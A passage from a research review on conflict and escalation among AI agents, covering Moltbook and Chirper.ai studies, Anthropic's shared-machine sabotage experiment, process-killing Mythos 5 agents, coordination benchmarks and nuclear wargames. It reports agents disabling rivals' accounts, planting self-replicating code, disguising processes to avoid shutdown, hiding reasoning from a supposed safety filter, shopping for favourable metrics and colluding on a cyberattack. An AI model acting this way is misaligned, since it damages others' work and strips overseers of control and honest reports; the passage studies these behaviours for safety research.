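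Shuffling cannot separate contagion from shared subjects, because it removes both. When the researchers excluded the most active tenth of agents, the rate of negative replies to negative content fell from 29.7 to 23.5 per cent, so prolific accounts may have produced a good part of the effect. They found no sign that negativity built up overnight. The average sentiment of comments correlated about as strongly with that of the previous day's posts (0.54) as with that of the same day's posts (0.55), although a slow trend in both comments and posts could hide a delayed effect.

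The most convincing evidence for contagion comes from simulated Reddit threads rather than Moltbook. Wang and colleagues varied only the first reply in each thread, and a hostile one made the agents that replied later more toxic. Contagion therefore probably explains some of the clustering on Moltbook, but how much is unknown.

### Clusters of hostility without feuds

Although hostility clustered in threads, agents rarely answered it with more hostility. *MoltNet* reports that most hostile comments received no reply and that most of the replies they did receive were neutral, which it interprets as a preference for disengaging. But agents on Moltbook hardly ever answer comments of any kind. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 per cent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. The low reply rate for hostile comments would therefore be evidence of restraint only if it were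 lower than the rate for friendly ones.

Part of the explanation is that agents seldom see attacks on them. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the author of the post never commented. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for finding replies to an agent's own posts, so an insult in the replies would usually never enter the agent's context. A new version then made answering those replies the first priority, but over the next four days the share of threads in which the author took part barely changed, from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Either four days was too short for the change to take effect, or the missing step was not the only obstacle.

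Retaliation also requires two agents to meet again, but contact on Moltbook was mostly one-way. Estimates of reciprocity, the share of interactions that the other agent returned, range from 1.1 per cent in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) to 4.1 per cent in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026). Studies of people on social networks report roughly 20 to 60 per cent.

A thread can still become hostile under these conditions. If 50 agents each commented on a post after reading only that post, then at *MoltNet*'s rates about seven of the comments would be hostile if the post was hostile, and about two if it was peaceful. The hostile thread would look like a fight, but the commenters would all be responding to the post rather than to each other. The post's author would probably never return, so no two agents would be likely to trade insults.

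For a quarrel to sustain itself through replies, each hostile comment must draw at least one hostile reply on average. This is the same reasoning as for the gain of an exchange, applied to the number of hostile comments instead of their harshness. If a quarter of the replies to hostile comments are hostile, each hostile comment needs four replies to produce one more, but most receive none. On Moltbook, the number of hostile comments in a quarrel falls towards zero after one or two rounds of replies, so feuds die out even if agents are quite willing to be rude.

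Agents did sometimes object to conduct that harmed a whole community. In February, a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 flooded the site with machine-readable posts. *MoltNet* found 886 posts discussing the flood in submolts unrelated to tokens, and 305 of these were complaints. Agents also complained in half of the communities that discussed the scheme but had not been flooded themselves. *MoltNet* regards these complaints as norm enforcement. If so, enforcement was rare, with about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts.

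### Karma without much competition

Agents on Moltbook collect karma, a public score based on votes, so researchers could also use the site to study whether agents pursue status. *MoltNet* compared each agent's activity before and after its most upvoted post. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60 per cent of posts came after that post, compared with about 35 per cent among agents with less karma. The paper concludes that upvotes encourage posting.

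If votes had no effect and an agent's most popular post fell at a random point, about half of its posts would come after that one, so 60 per cent is a modest excess. The excess may also be due to timing, because attention was easiest to get in the first days, before the number of posts grew rapidly. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent after the heartbeat became more frequent on 5 February. An agent that joined early and kept posting would therefore tend to have its most popular post near the start, whatever effect the votes had.

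*MoltNet* also reports that agents' posts tended to match their personas less closely after their most upvoted post. It scored how similar each agent's posts were in meaning to the agent's description of itself, with 1 meaning identical. Among 9,214 agents, the average score fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and the score fell for 71 per cent of agents.

The token flood could produce such a fall even if votes had no influence. Token posts made up 57.2 per cent of all posts, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. They contain code and do not resemble any agent's persona. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts score 0.35 for similarity to its persona and its token posts score 0.10. If it makes no token posts before its peak and they make up 40 per cent of its posts afterwards, its average falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The comparison's inclusion criteria did not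 exclude token posts. Similarity to the persona also fell among agents in general during their first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, so agents drifted even without a reward.

A stricter test found no effect of votes on what agents wrote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided each agent's history into blocks of posts (ten, for example) and checked whether the next block moved closer in meaning to the agent's best-rated posts and away from its worst-rated ones. They then repeated the calculation with the ratings shuffled at random. The two sets of results overlapped almost completely, so agents did not adjust their writing to earn more votes. This method handles gradual drift better than a single before-and-after comparison because the shuffled version contains the same drift.

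Li and colleagues also found no lasting leaders when they ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other agents that were themselves receiving attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that karma had almost no relationship with activity, and the account with the most karma in their data had written four posts. Agents therefore had little standing to compete for.

Agents on Moltbook almost never downvoted, though a downvote would be the easiest way for an agent set on outranking others to attack a rival's standing. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and 19,340 downvotes against 3.16 million upvotes on posts. But agents mostly followed the checklist, which did not include voting of any kind until March. When the new checklist included an instruction to upvote what they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4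 to 4.8 per cent.

### The people behind the agents

Some of the most dramatic hostility on Moltbook probably came from people. Li recounts that the security company Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts. 404 Media, a news outlet, reported that the exposed system let anyone post as any agent. Li looked for signs of human involvement in six viral themes, including claims of consciousness, an invented religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with an agent clearly acting on its own.

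An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will make the intervals uneven. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and classified agents with results below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced.

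These percentages are shaky because the heartbeat changed in the middle of Li's two-week sample. If an agent followed the checklist perfectly, posting every four hours for eight days and every half hour for the next six, its intervals would average one hour with a standard deviation of about 1.22 hours. Li's measure would class that agent as human-influenced. Li tries to validate the method using the site's 44-hour shutdown in early February, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened afterward. It says that human-influenced agents returned first, and also that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their human operators did.

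The evidence about the manifestos is somewhat stronger. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent after it, when every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. That is consistent with a few people producing them, although interest could have faded anyway. The account that posted the first manifesto had ambiguous timing. Zhang and colleagues counted about 21 posts in favour of humans for each one against, so hostility to them was marginal even in the first nine days.

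Li's clearest evidence comes from four accounts that wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script under common control. Three of these accounts, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. Those posts urged agents to break free of human control.

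Zhang and colleagues report that posts they classed as attacks scored six times as high as normal posts, and conclude that the platform amplifies attacks. But the scores are more likely to reflect manipulated voting than agents' approval of hostile posts. The four top posts had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each when the data contained only 27,269 agents, and together they account for more than half of the average score for attack posts. Zhang and colleagues also mention a post explaining a flaw that let a script cast many votes at once.

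### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an earlier network of agents, was better suited to feuds because each agent had a memory of its past actions and could look up posts that mentioned it. The agents chose each action from a menu, which also let them post, reply, and follow others. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed about 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. The models behind the agents are now several generations old.

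A toxicity classifier found at least one toxic post from 31 per cent of the agents. Toxic posts could still have been rare, because the average agent posted about 219 times. If every agent had posted that often and toxic posts had occurred at random, a rate of about one in 600 would have produced the 31 per cent figure. The true rate could be higher, since some agents wrote many toxic posts. Most of the toxic material came from moderately toxic agents, as it does among people. On Moltbook, a handful of accounts produced much more of it.

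Toxic agents on Chirper.ai formed hostile camps to a lesser extent than people do. Hashemi and Macy measured this with a coefficient that is 0 when agents follow others regardless of toxicity and 1 when toxic agents link only to one another. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Counting only agents with at least four toxic posts as toxic raised it to 0.100, half or less of the human figures. Of the agents that had posted something toxic, 80 per cent received slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20 per cent received far more on their toxic posts.

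Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. Half of the agents first received a brief prompt to consider the harm the post might do, and their stated willingness to share it was 43 per cent lower. The researchers did not test whether the prompt reduced toxicity in the agents' later posts.

Agents on Chirper.ai also seemed to influence one another more than agents on Moltbook. The similarity between connected agents' posts rose about sixfold in a year, and it rose even among agents that started without an assigned personality. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues found that commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to it. Memory and a longer period of contact could explain the difference. A general shift in what agents on Chirper.ai wrote about could also explain it, because the published comparison has no shuffled baseline,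 like the one Li and colleagues used, to rule this out.

If the influence was real, Chirper.ai was a better place than Moltbook to look for feuds, because its agents could remember an attacker, find the attack and answer it. Hashemi and Macy measured toxic posts and who followed whom. They did not measure whether insulted agents insulted their attackers back, though their data should make this possible.

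## Sabotage between agents given incompatible tasks on one system

Coding agents on a shared machine can interfere with each other's work by overwriting files, stopping programs or disabling accounts. Agents on Moltbook could insult each other but had little power to do this. In the August 2026 report that covered its pricing experiment, Anthropic also described what happened when coding agents on a shared machine had conflicting orders.

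### Three rewrites of one backend

In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked through Claude Code on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Anthropic told each agent to convert the backend to a different language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* gives the languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript. No agent knew about the others at the start. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

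The agents could not all succeed, because there was only one backend to convert. When one agent put its version into service, it displaced another agent's, and the second agent found that its work had stopped running for no visible reason. According to Anthropic, all the models it tested quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents then disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's. Some disguised their own software to protect it, for example as a routine system monitor. Anthropic calls some of the code self-replicating malware and says the sabotage became increasingly aggressive.

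This is much clearer escalation than anything in the experiments on language or repeated games, although Anthropic did not score the severity of each act, so nobody can calculate a gain from it. Unlike an insult, a program that shuts down a rival's processes on a loop keeps doing so after the agent that wrote it has turned to something else or decided to make peace. To end the conflict, agents therefore have to remove their attack programs as well as change their plans, and they did so in many of the runs that ended in agreement.

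### Mistaking a conflicting task for an attack

The agents' first inference was wrong, since each of the others was only trying to install what Anthropic had asked for, but it was an easy mistake to make. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of deliberate obstruction and a 90 per cent chance of ordinary faults. If its program would stop after 90 per cent of restarts under obstruction and after 30 per cent with ordinary faults, then after three stops in a row it should put the chance of obstruction at 75 per cent. Another agent with a legitimate but conflicting task would cause the same three stops. The displaced agent cannot tell that agent from a saboteur by counting interruptions, so it would have to ask what the other was trying to do, or find out some other way.

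An agent's mistaken belief that someone is obstructing it also tends to become true. Once agent A deliberately shuts down agent B's program, B is right to believe this. If A has disguised its software, B will find it harder to discover that A has a task of its own.

A similar conflict had already arisen by accident among Mythos 5 agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found agents killing one another's processes while working on maths problems. A fault in the surrounding software had sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a request limit. Many of these agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised processes, launched decoys and wrote background programs to kill duplicates.

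Some agents also wrote their reasoning in what they called a "disguised vocabulary", because they wrongly believed that a safety filter was scanning it and killing their processes when it found certain keywords. This mistake made a truce less likely, since an agent has to recognise that it has peers before it can negotiate with them.

Shared resources and unexplained interruptions were enough to cause conflict between the maths agents, even though their goals were compatible and nobody had set out to make them fight. However, Anthropic describes only this one instance and does not report how it ended.

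### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic classified the backend runs by how they ended. A run ended by *force* if one agent removed the others' access, and by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a *truce* if every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs (about 118 of 120), and the underlying rate is probably between 94 and 99.5 per cent. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, a difference far too large to be chance. Those two models left dozens of conflicts unresolved, whereas most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

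In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents left messages in the shared code or in text files. They explained their conflicting instructions, sometimes apologised, and asked for a human to intervene.

Agents can use a good deal of force before reaching a truce, so a high truce rate does not mean they did little damage. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking out the others, then reversed the lockout, and the run ended in a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The lockout may also have influenced the others' agreement, because an agent that has just locked out its rivals negotiates from a strong position.

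A similar imbalance can be harder to see when agents hold back. In one reasoning trace, Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access but worried that this could harm real colleagues. If two agents hold back for such reasons and the third continues, the third can convert the backend to its own language, as it could have by force.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the backend. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and one reasoning trace included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their tasks.

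A contest is far better than sabotage, but the agents were still competing over the rules. They also made a decision that belonged to whoever had given the orders. A developer might want TypeScript because the rest of the team can maintain it, and a speed test would not measure that. If the agents had stopped and asked for instructions, as they did in some other runs, people would have made the choice.

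### Anthropic's account and a simpler one

Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends on two things. The first is whether a model consistently considers what other agents want and how they will react. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to do this. The second is how a model uses its autonomy. Developers want agents that can get past obstacles without help, but the same ability lets an agent treat another agent as an obstacle. An agent with good judgement would recognise when to stop and ask.

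The two older models also coordinated badly when they shared a goal, which supports the first part of this account. In another experiment in the report, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add code to the project) and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their proposals accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Agents could not do this when three of them had to convert the same backend. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared code extensively and got most of its proposals accepted.

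A simpler explanation for the sabotage is that each agent was only trying to complete its task. This can produce escalation without any hostility. Suppose that each agent reinstalls its version at random moments, four times an hour on average. The share of the time that one agent's version is live is

its own rate of reinstalling ÷ the total rate of all three agents,

which is 4/12, or a third. If one agent doubles its rate to eight, its share rises to 8/16, or a half. If the others respond by doubling theirs, everyone is back at a third, but the backend now changes 24 times an hour instead of 12. At one minute of downtime per change, it would be out of service for about 24 minutes in every hour. An agent that locks out the other two raises its share to 100 per cent and ends the disruption. Mythos Preview's reasoning about revoking access followed this logic, because it weighed the harm to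 colleagues against an endless "deploy war" that would make the system unusable.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth created a similar problem. With no other way to coordinate, they checked the system about 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

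The desire to finish a task explains the attacks fairly well, but not the truces. An agent that cared only about converting the backend to Go would have no reason to concede to Rust after losing a contest. It also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 ended their conflicts so differently under similar instructions. The best explanation is that the conflicting orders created the fight and differences between the models affected how it ended. Those differences could come from general ability or from training that rewards cooperation, and the experiment does not separate the two.

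Anthropic doesn't describe any agent that kept attacking after giving up its own task, which would have been a sign of revenge. The test suggested earlier, giving an agent another route to its goal, would be easy to run here by letting each agent put its version at a separate address.

### Overwriting without hostility

Coding agents can also undo one another's work without suspecting an attack. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests for the same software, as if from two developers who had not spoken. Contradictory requests needed conflicting changes to the same code. For example, each might add an option in the same position. A careful programmer could still satisfy both. Complementary requests needed the agents to agree on how their two pieces would connect. The table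 gives the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with a shared file for messages | 20% | 63% |
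| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Agents working at the same time edited separate copies of the code, so they could not interfere with each other until the researchers combined the results. In 58 per cent of the contradictory failures, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets. Most of these agents had done what their own developer wanted.

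When agents took turns on the same copy, the second overwrote the first's work in 23 per cent of handovers with contradictory requests and 5 per cent with complementary ones. After an overwrite, the first agent's request passed its tests in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 73 per cent otherwise, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed.

Access to the history of edits doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15 to 30 per cent of handovers. Agents with a second turn also redid earlier work in 39 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent without the history. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, treated them as incorrect attempts and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

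The transcripts of these runs suggest that the agents treated each other's changes as mistakes to correct. A log of the runs could easily look like retaliation, because agent B removes A's change and A then puts it back. Researchers who count these reverts will therefore overestimate retaliation unless they also check why the agents made them.

These results partly support Anthropic's emphasis on considering other agents' goals. Neither telling Opus 4.8 that a peer existed nor providing the shared file for messages brought a statistically significant improvement. Agents working simultaneously on contradictory requests came close to the single agent's success rate only when each could also read the other's request. However, those agents were also told to solve both problems together, so the improvement may reflect permission to serve the other developer as well as better information.

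### Agents that negotiate before they act

In the backend experiment, the agents discovered the conflict only after they had started damaging one another's work. A system that detects overlapping tasks could let them negotiate earlier. *MPAC* (2026) proposes rules under which agents announce what they intend to change and a coordinator warns them of overlaps. In one demonstration, two Claude agents planned to edit the same login code, one to fix a security flaw and the other to reorganise it. In separate calls to the model, both concluded that the security fix should go first. This conflict was easy to resolve because one job was urgent and the other could follow it. Taking turns would not have helped the three backend agents, since each new version would have replaced the last.

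Agents with a lasting conflict over a resource can also reach agreements. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five agents each had to rebuild a different program before a deadline, but only one at a time could use the shared system for running code. They bid credits for time on it and could send private messages. Recent large models developed lasting arrangements, such as returning favours, taking turns and protecting their reputations. Claude Opus 5 showed reciprocity in 19 per cent of negotiating rounds and concern for reputation in 30 per cent. Reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment," one agent gave up an advantage to honour an earlier deal.

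These arrangements depended on memory. With Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, reciprocity fell from 18 per cent of rounds to zero when agents could remember only the current round. The arrangements also weakened over time. Between the first and last quarters of the experiment, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kumar and colleagues compare this rise to a bidding war and suggest their own design contributed, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not finished the job.

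The agents in the bidding war stayed within the rules. They could not have deleted each other's files or locked each other out, because each agent's task ran in its own isolated container. They could also talk from the start, and they met repeatedly. The backend agents could do each other real harm, could not talk from the start, and did not meet repeatedly. Because the studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

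Agents that cooperate readily also pose risks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes how OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face during testing. He argues that training agents to defer to a group could encourage this kind of collusion, while training them to resist other agents could make them pursue their own goals more rigidly and cause more conflict. He also suspects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that small mistakes lead to serious conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative. The accident with the maths agents fits this concern, although it does not show that training was the cause.

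### How far the backend result carries

Anthropic built the conflict into the experiment by giving three agents orders that could not all succeed and enough power over the shared machine to disable one another's accounts. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, recommended giving agents only the permissions their task requires. Without the power to change accounts, the backend agents could not have settled the conflict by disabling them, but they could still have kept replacing one another's versions, because installing a version was part of the job.

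The agents in each run were also copies of the same model, and Anthropic stresses that copies tend to act alike. When it started 30 agents at once in an early version of the game experiment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity could make truces easier among copies of a conciliatory model and fights worse among copies of a forceful one. In a mixed group, a forceful agent would have an advantage because it can lock out the others on its own, while a truce needs everyone's agreement. If three agents each had an independent 20 per cent chance of using a lockout, at least one would do so in 49 per cent of runs. Mythos 5's truce rate might therefore fall sharply if one of the three agents were a model like Opus 4.6.

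Several groups of agents asked for a human to intervene, but Anthropic does not describe anyone answering. In an ordinary workplace, a developer might notice the first failed installation and cancel two of the tasks. A conflict has far more time to grow when nobody makes a decision for four hours, although agents that work overnight could easily face a similar delay.

None of this shows how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment, and Kumar and colleagues cite other reports of agents that held locks on shared files for too long or killed another program to free a resource. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found fights between agents in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it checked, but most of those outputs probably came from agents with no other agent to fight. To estimate the risk for teams that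 run several agents on one system, Anthropic would have to look only at occasions when agents' tasks or resources overlapped.

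## Whether fatigue, embarrassment or anything like them ends an exchange

Some of the conflicts described so far ended in agreement, and others lasted until the experiment stopped. People stop arguing when they get tired, decide it isn't worth it, or become ashamed of how they are behaving. One suggestion is that agents have none of these reasons to stop, so their exchanges should run longer or grow harsher than human ones.

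The claim that agents lack what ends conflicts between people is true only if conflict tires people, shames them or uses up their resources, and these effects make them stop. Agents must also lack both these effects and any substitute for them. An agent that cannot tire might still stop because its harness limits the number of turns.

A longer exchange is not always more harmful. Let *s* be the chance that an exchange ends after any given act, and *k* its gain, the hostility of each act relative to the one before. If the opening act has a hostility of 1, the expected total is

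1 / (1 − *k*(1 − *s*)),

as long as *k*(1 − *s*) is below 1. Two people with a gain of 1.1 and a one-in-five chance of stopping after each act produce a total of about 8.3. Two agents that never stop produce 10 if their gain is 0.9, but only 5 if it is 0.8. With a gain of 1 or more and no chance of stopping, the total grows without limit. The missing brakes therefore matter most for agents that at least match the hostility they receive.

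### What makes people stop

In his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*, the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as the positive social value that people claim for themselves in an encounter. When someone gives offence, people often repair the damage in a set order. Someone points out the offence, the offender apologises or explains, the offended person accepts this, and the offender thanks them. But Goffman also described people who use these conventions to score points. Concern for face can therefore prolong a quarrel if backing down would look weak.

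The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Brenda Buswell argued in 1997 that embarrassment works as appeasement. An embarrassed person looks away, lowers their head and may blush, and people who see this tend to be more forgiving. On this account, embarrassment ends a conflict partly by affecting the other side, so the other side has to see it.

Losses matter more in long conflicts. The political scientist William Zartman argues that warring parties become ready to negotiate when they are in a *mutually hurting stalemate*, where neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, and when both can see a way out. A side that still expects to win may put up with heavy losses.

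Fatigue can be treated as a penalty that grows over time. Suppose each round of a dispute offers a 10 per cent chance of winning something worth 100 points, so fighting one more round is worth 10 points on average. If the penalty is 4 points in the first round and tiredness adds 1 point in each later round, it reaches 10 in round seven, and continuing is no longer worthwhile. For an agent that does not tire, the penalty stays at 4. But a fixed penalty of 11 points per round would stop that agent from starting, so an agent can find a conflict not worth fighting even without fatigue.

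### People escalate too

Fatigue, embarrassment and similar limits do not always stop escalation quickly. The volunteers in the finger-pressing experiment by Shergill and colleagues escalated within eight turns, which gave them little time to tire.

Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, compared closely matched online and face-to-face interactions. Impoliteness was about equally common in both, and people returned it in both, although it escalated differently and third parties played different roles. The similarity is evidence against visible embarrassment being a strong restraint, since people would then be noticeably ruder online, where nobody can see them blush. However, people can still lose face in writing.

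People can also become more hostile towards a chatbot as a conversation goes on. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. In conversations with at least twelve user turns, the share of turns containing hostile language, mainly profanity, insults and threats, rose from 0.53 per cent at turn two to 1.25 per cent at turn twelve.

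The same conversations appear at every point, so the rise cannot come from polite users leaving early. But the figures therefore exclude anyone who got tired and left before turn twelve. They show that the users who stayed did not calm down, but they don't measure how many had already left because of fatigue.

The detector was also unreliable. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the flagged turns, it judged only 30 per cent of the insults and 49 per cent of the threats to be genuine. Many false alarms came from fiction or role-play, which may have become cruder as the stories developed. The models did not insult the users back, so this is evidence about human frustration more than about feuds.

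### Wikipedia's tireless bots

The idea of machines that fight without tiring owes much to *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues. The paper covers ten years of edits on Wikipedia, where volunteers run simple programs called bots to do jobs such as repairing links. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over that period, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

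Bots make far more edits than most people do, so the averages do not show that bots are more quarrelsome. People often responded within minutes, while bots typically took about a month to respond to each other because many of them work through articles in a fixed order.

Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied later in 2017 with a study of what the reverts did, and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename a page and later change the name back, bots update the redirects both times. The second update restores an earlier version, so it counts as a revert even though the bots are not in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts, but these were rare.

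Two Wikipedia bots with incompatible rules can keep undoing each other's work until a person changes the rules. Language model agents differ because they can read the record of an exchange, notice that it is making no progress and do something else, though they don't necessarily do so.

### Loops between language model agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues tried to trap agents in endless loops. They began after an apparent accident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. A user had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

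The researchers then made four deliberate attempts:

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing changes | The agent stopped after about three minutes |
| Monitor a file that each check also modifies | The agent started two background programs with no end condition |
| Compare notes with another agent | One agent mistook its own messages for a twin's, then worked this out and ended the conversation after about six minutes |
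| Reply to every message from another agent with a thought and a question | Accounts of the length differ |

According to the paper, the last conversation continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the project's website, which links to the logs, it lasted about an hour before the agents stopped their own scheduled replies. The shorter figure seems more plausible. If a message averaged 300 tokens, 60,000 tokens would be about 200 messages, which two agents replying promptly could easily exchange in an hour. Over nine days, they would have sent less than one message an hour.

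The conversation shows that agents can keep talking when someone instructs them to, but it was also friendly, unlike a feud, and the agents used it to design a way to coordinate their work.

Agents seem better at ending conversations than at ending the processes they start. The agent with the two background programs correctly explained how running ten of them would waste resources, but left both running and offered to build a larger version. An agent told to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly until Shapira and colleagues restricted it to unread ones. The attack programs in Anthropic's backend experiment posed the same problem in a hostile setting.

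### How often models back down in simulated crises

Simulated international crises offer many steps between peace and disaster, so researchers can see whether agents de-escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run fictional countries for 14 turns. The agents chose from 27 actions, and the researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

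All five models, now very old, escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns in any of three scenarios. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario without an initial attack, but most of the rises across models and scenarios were too small to distinguish from chance. The score also adds up a country's actions, so a country can look more aggressive just because it acts more often. Three acts of posturing, at 4 points each, count the same as one non-violent escalation at 12.

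Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but they did not test people in their own game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training or training to follow instructions chose nuclear escalation in about 7 per cent of its actions, while the ordinary version never chose it in the same scenario. Training may therefore restrain a model that has no fear of war. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar escalation risks in twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not remove them.

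In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied backing down more closely. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

The models sometimes de-escalated by using less force, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 45 choices (6.9 per cent). After a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the opponent de-escalated in 25 per cent of 268 cases. When the action was a tactical nuclear strike or worse, the opponent de-escalated in 18 per cent of cases.

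The rules explain much of this, because they gave a model that was trying to win little reason to concede. The side that took the more forceful action each turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A peaceful settlement earned nothing. Some prompts also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies, or that the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

The game did penalise fighting. If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost roughly 23 per cent of its conventional forces per turn. But one side could usually still win, so these losses seldom produced the stalemate that Zartman describes.

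The length of a game is also a poor measure of how severe the conflict was. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level in turn four, and one had won by turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, the mildest nuclear step.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, with no opponent and no score. The models chose among five responses, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time. These single answers cannot show whether a model would end an exchange, but they make it less likely that models refused to concede in Payne's games because they are generally unable to choose restraint.

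The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Payne ran only one game for most combinations of two models and a scenario, so some of those games could easily have gone differently.

### Limits, memory and other substitutes

A limit on turns, tokens or spending will end an exchange between agents that never tire. But if the agents know when the limit will come, it can encourage a final attack, like Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in the prisoner's dilemma.

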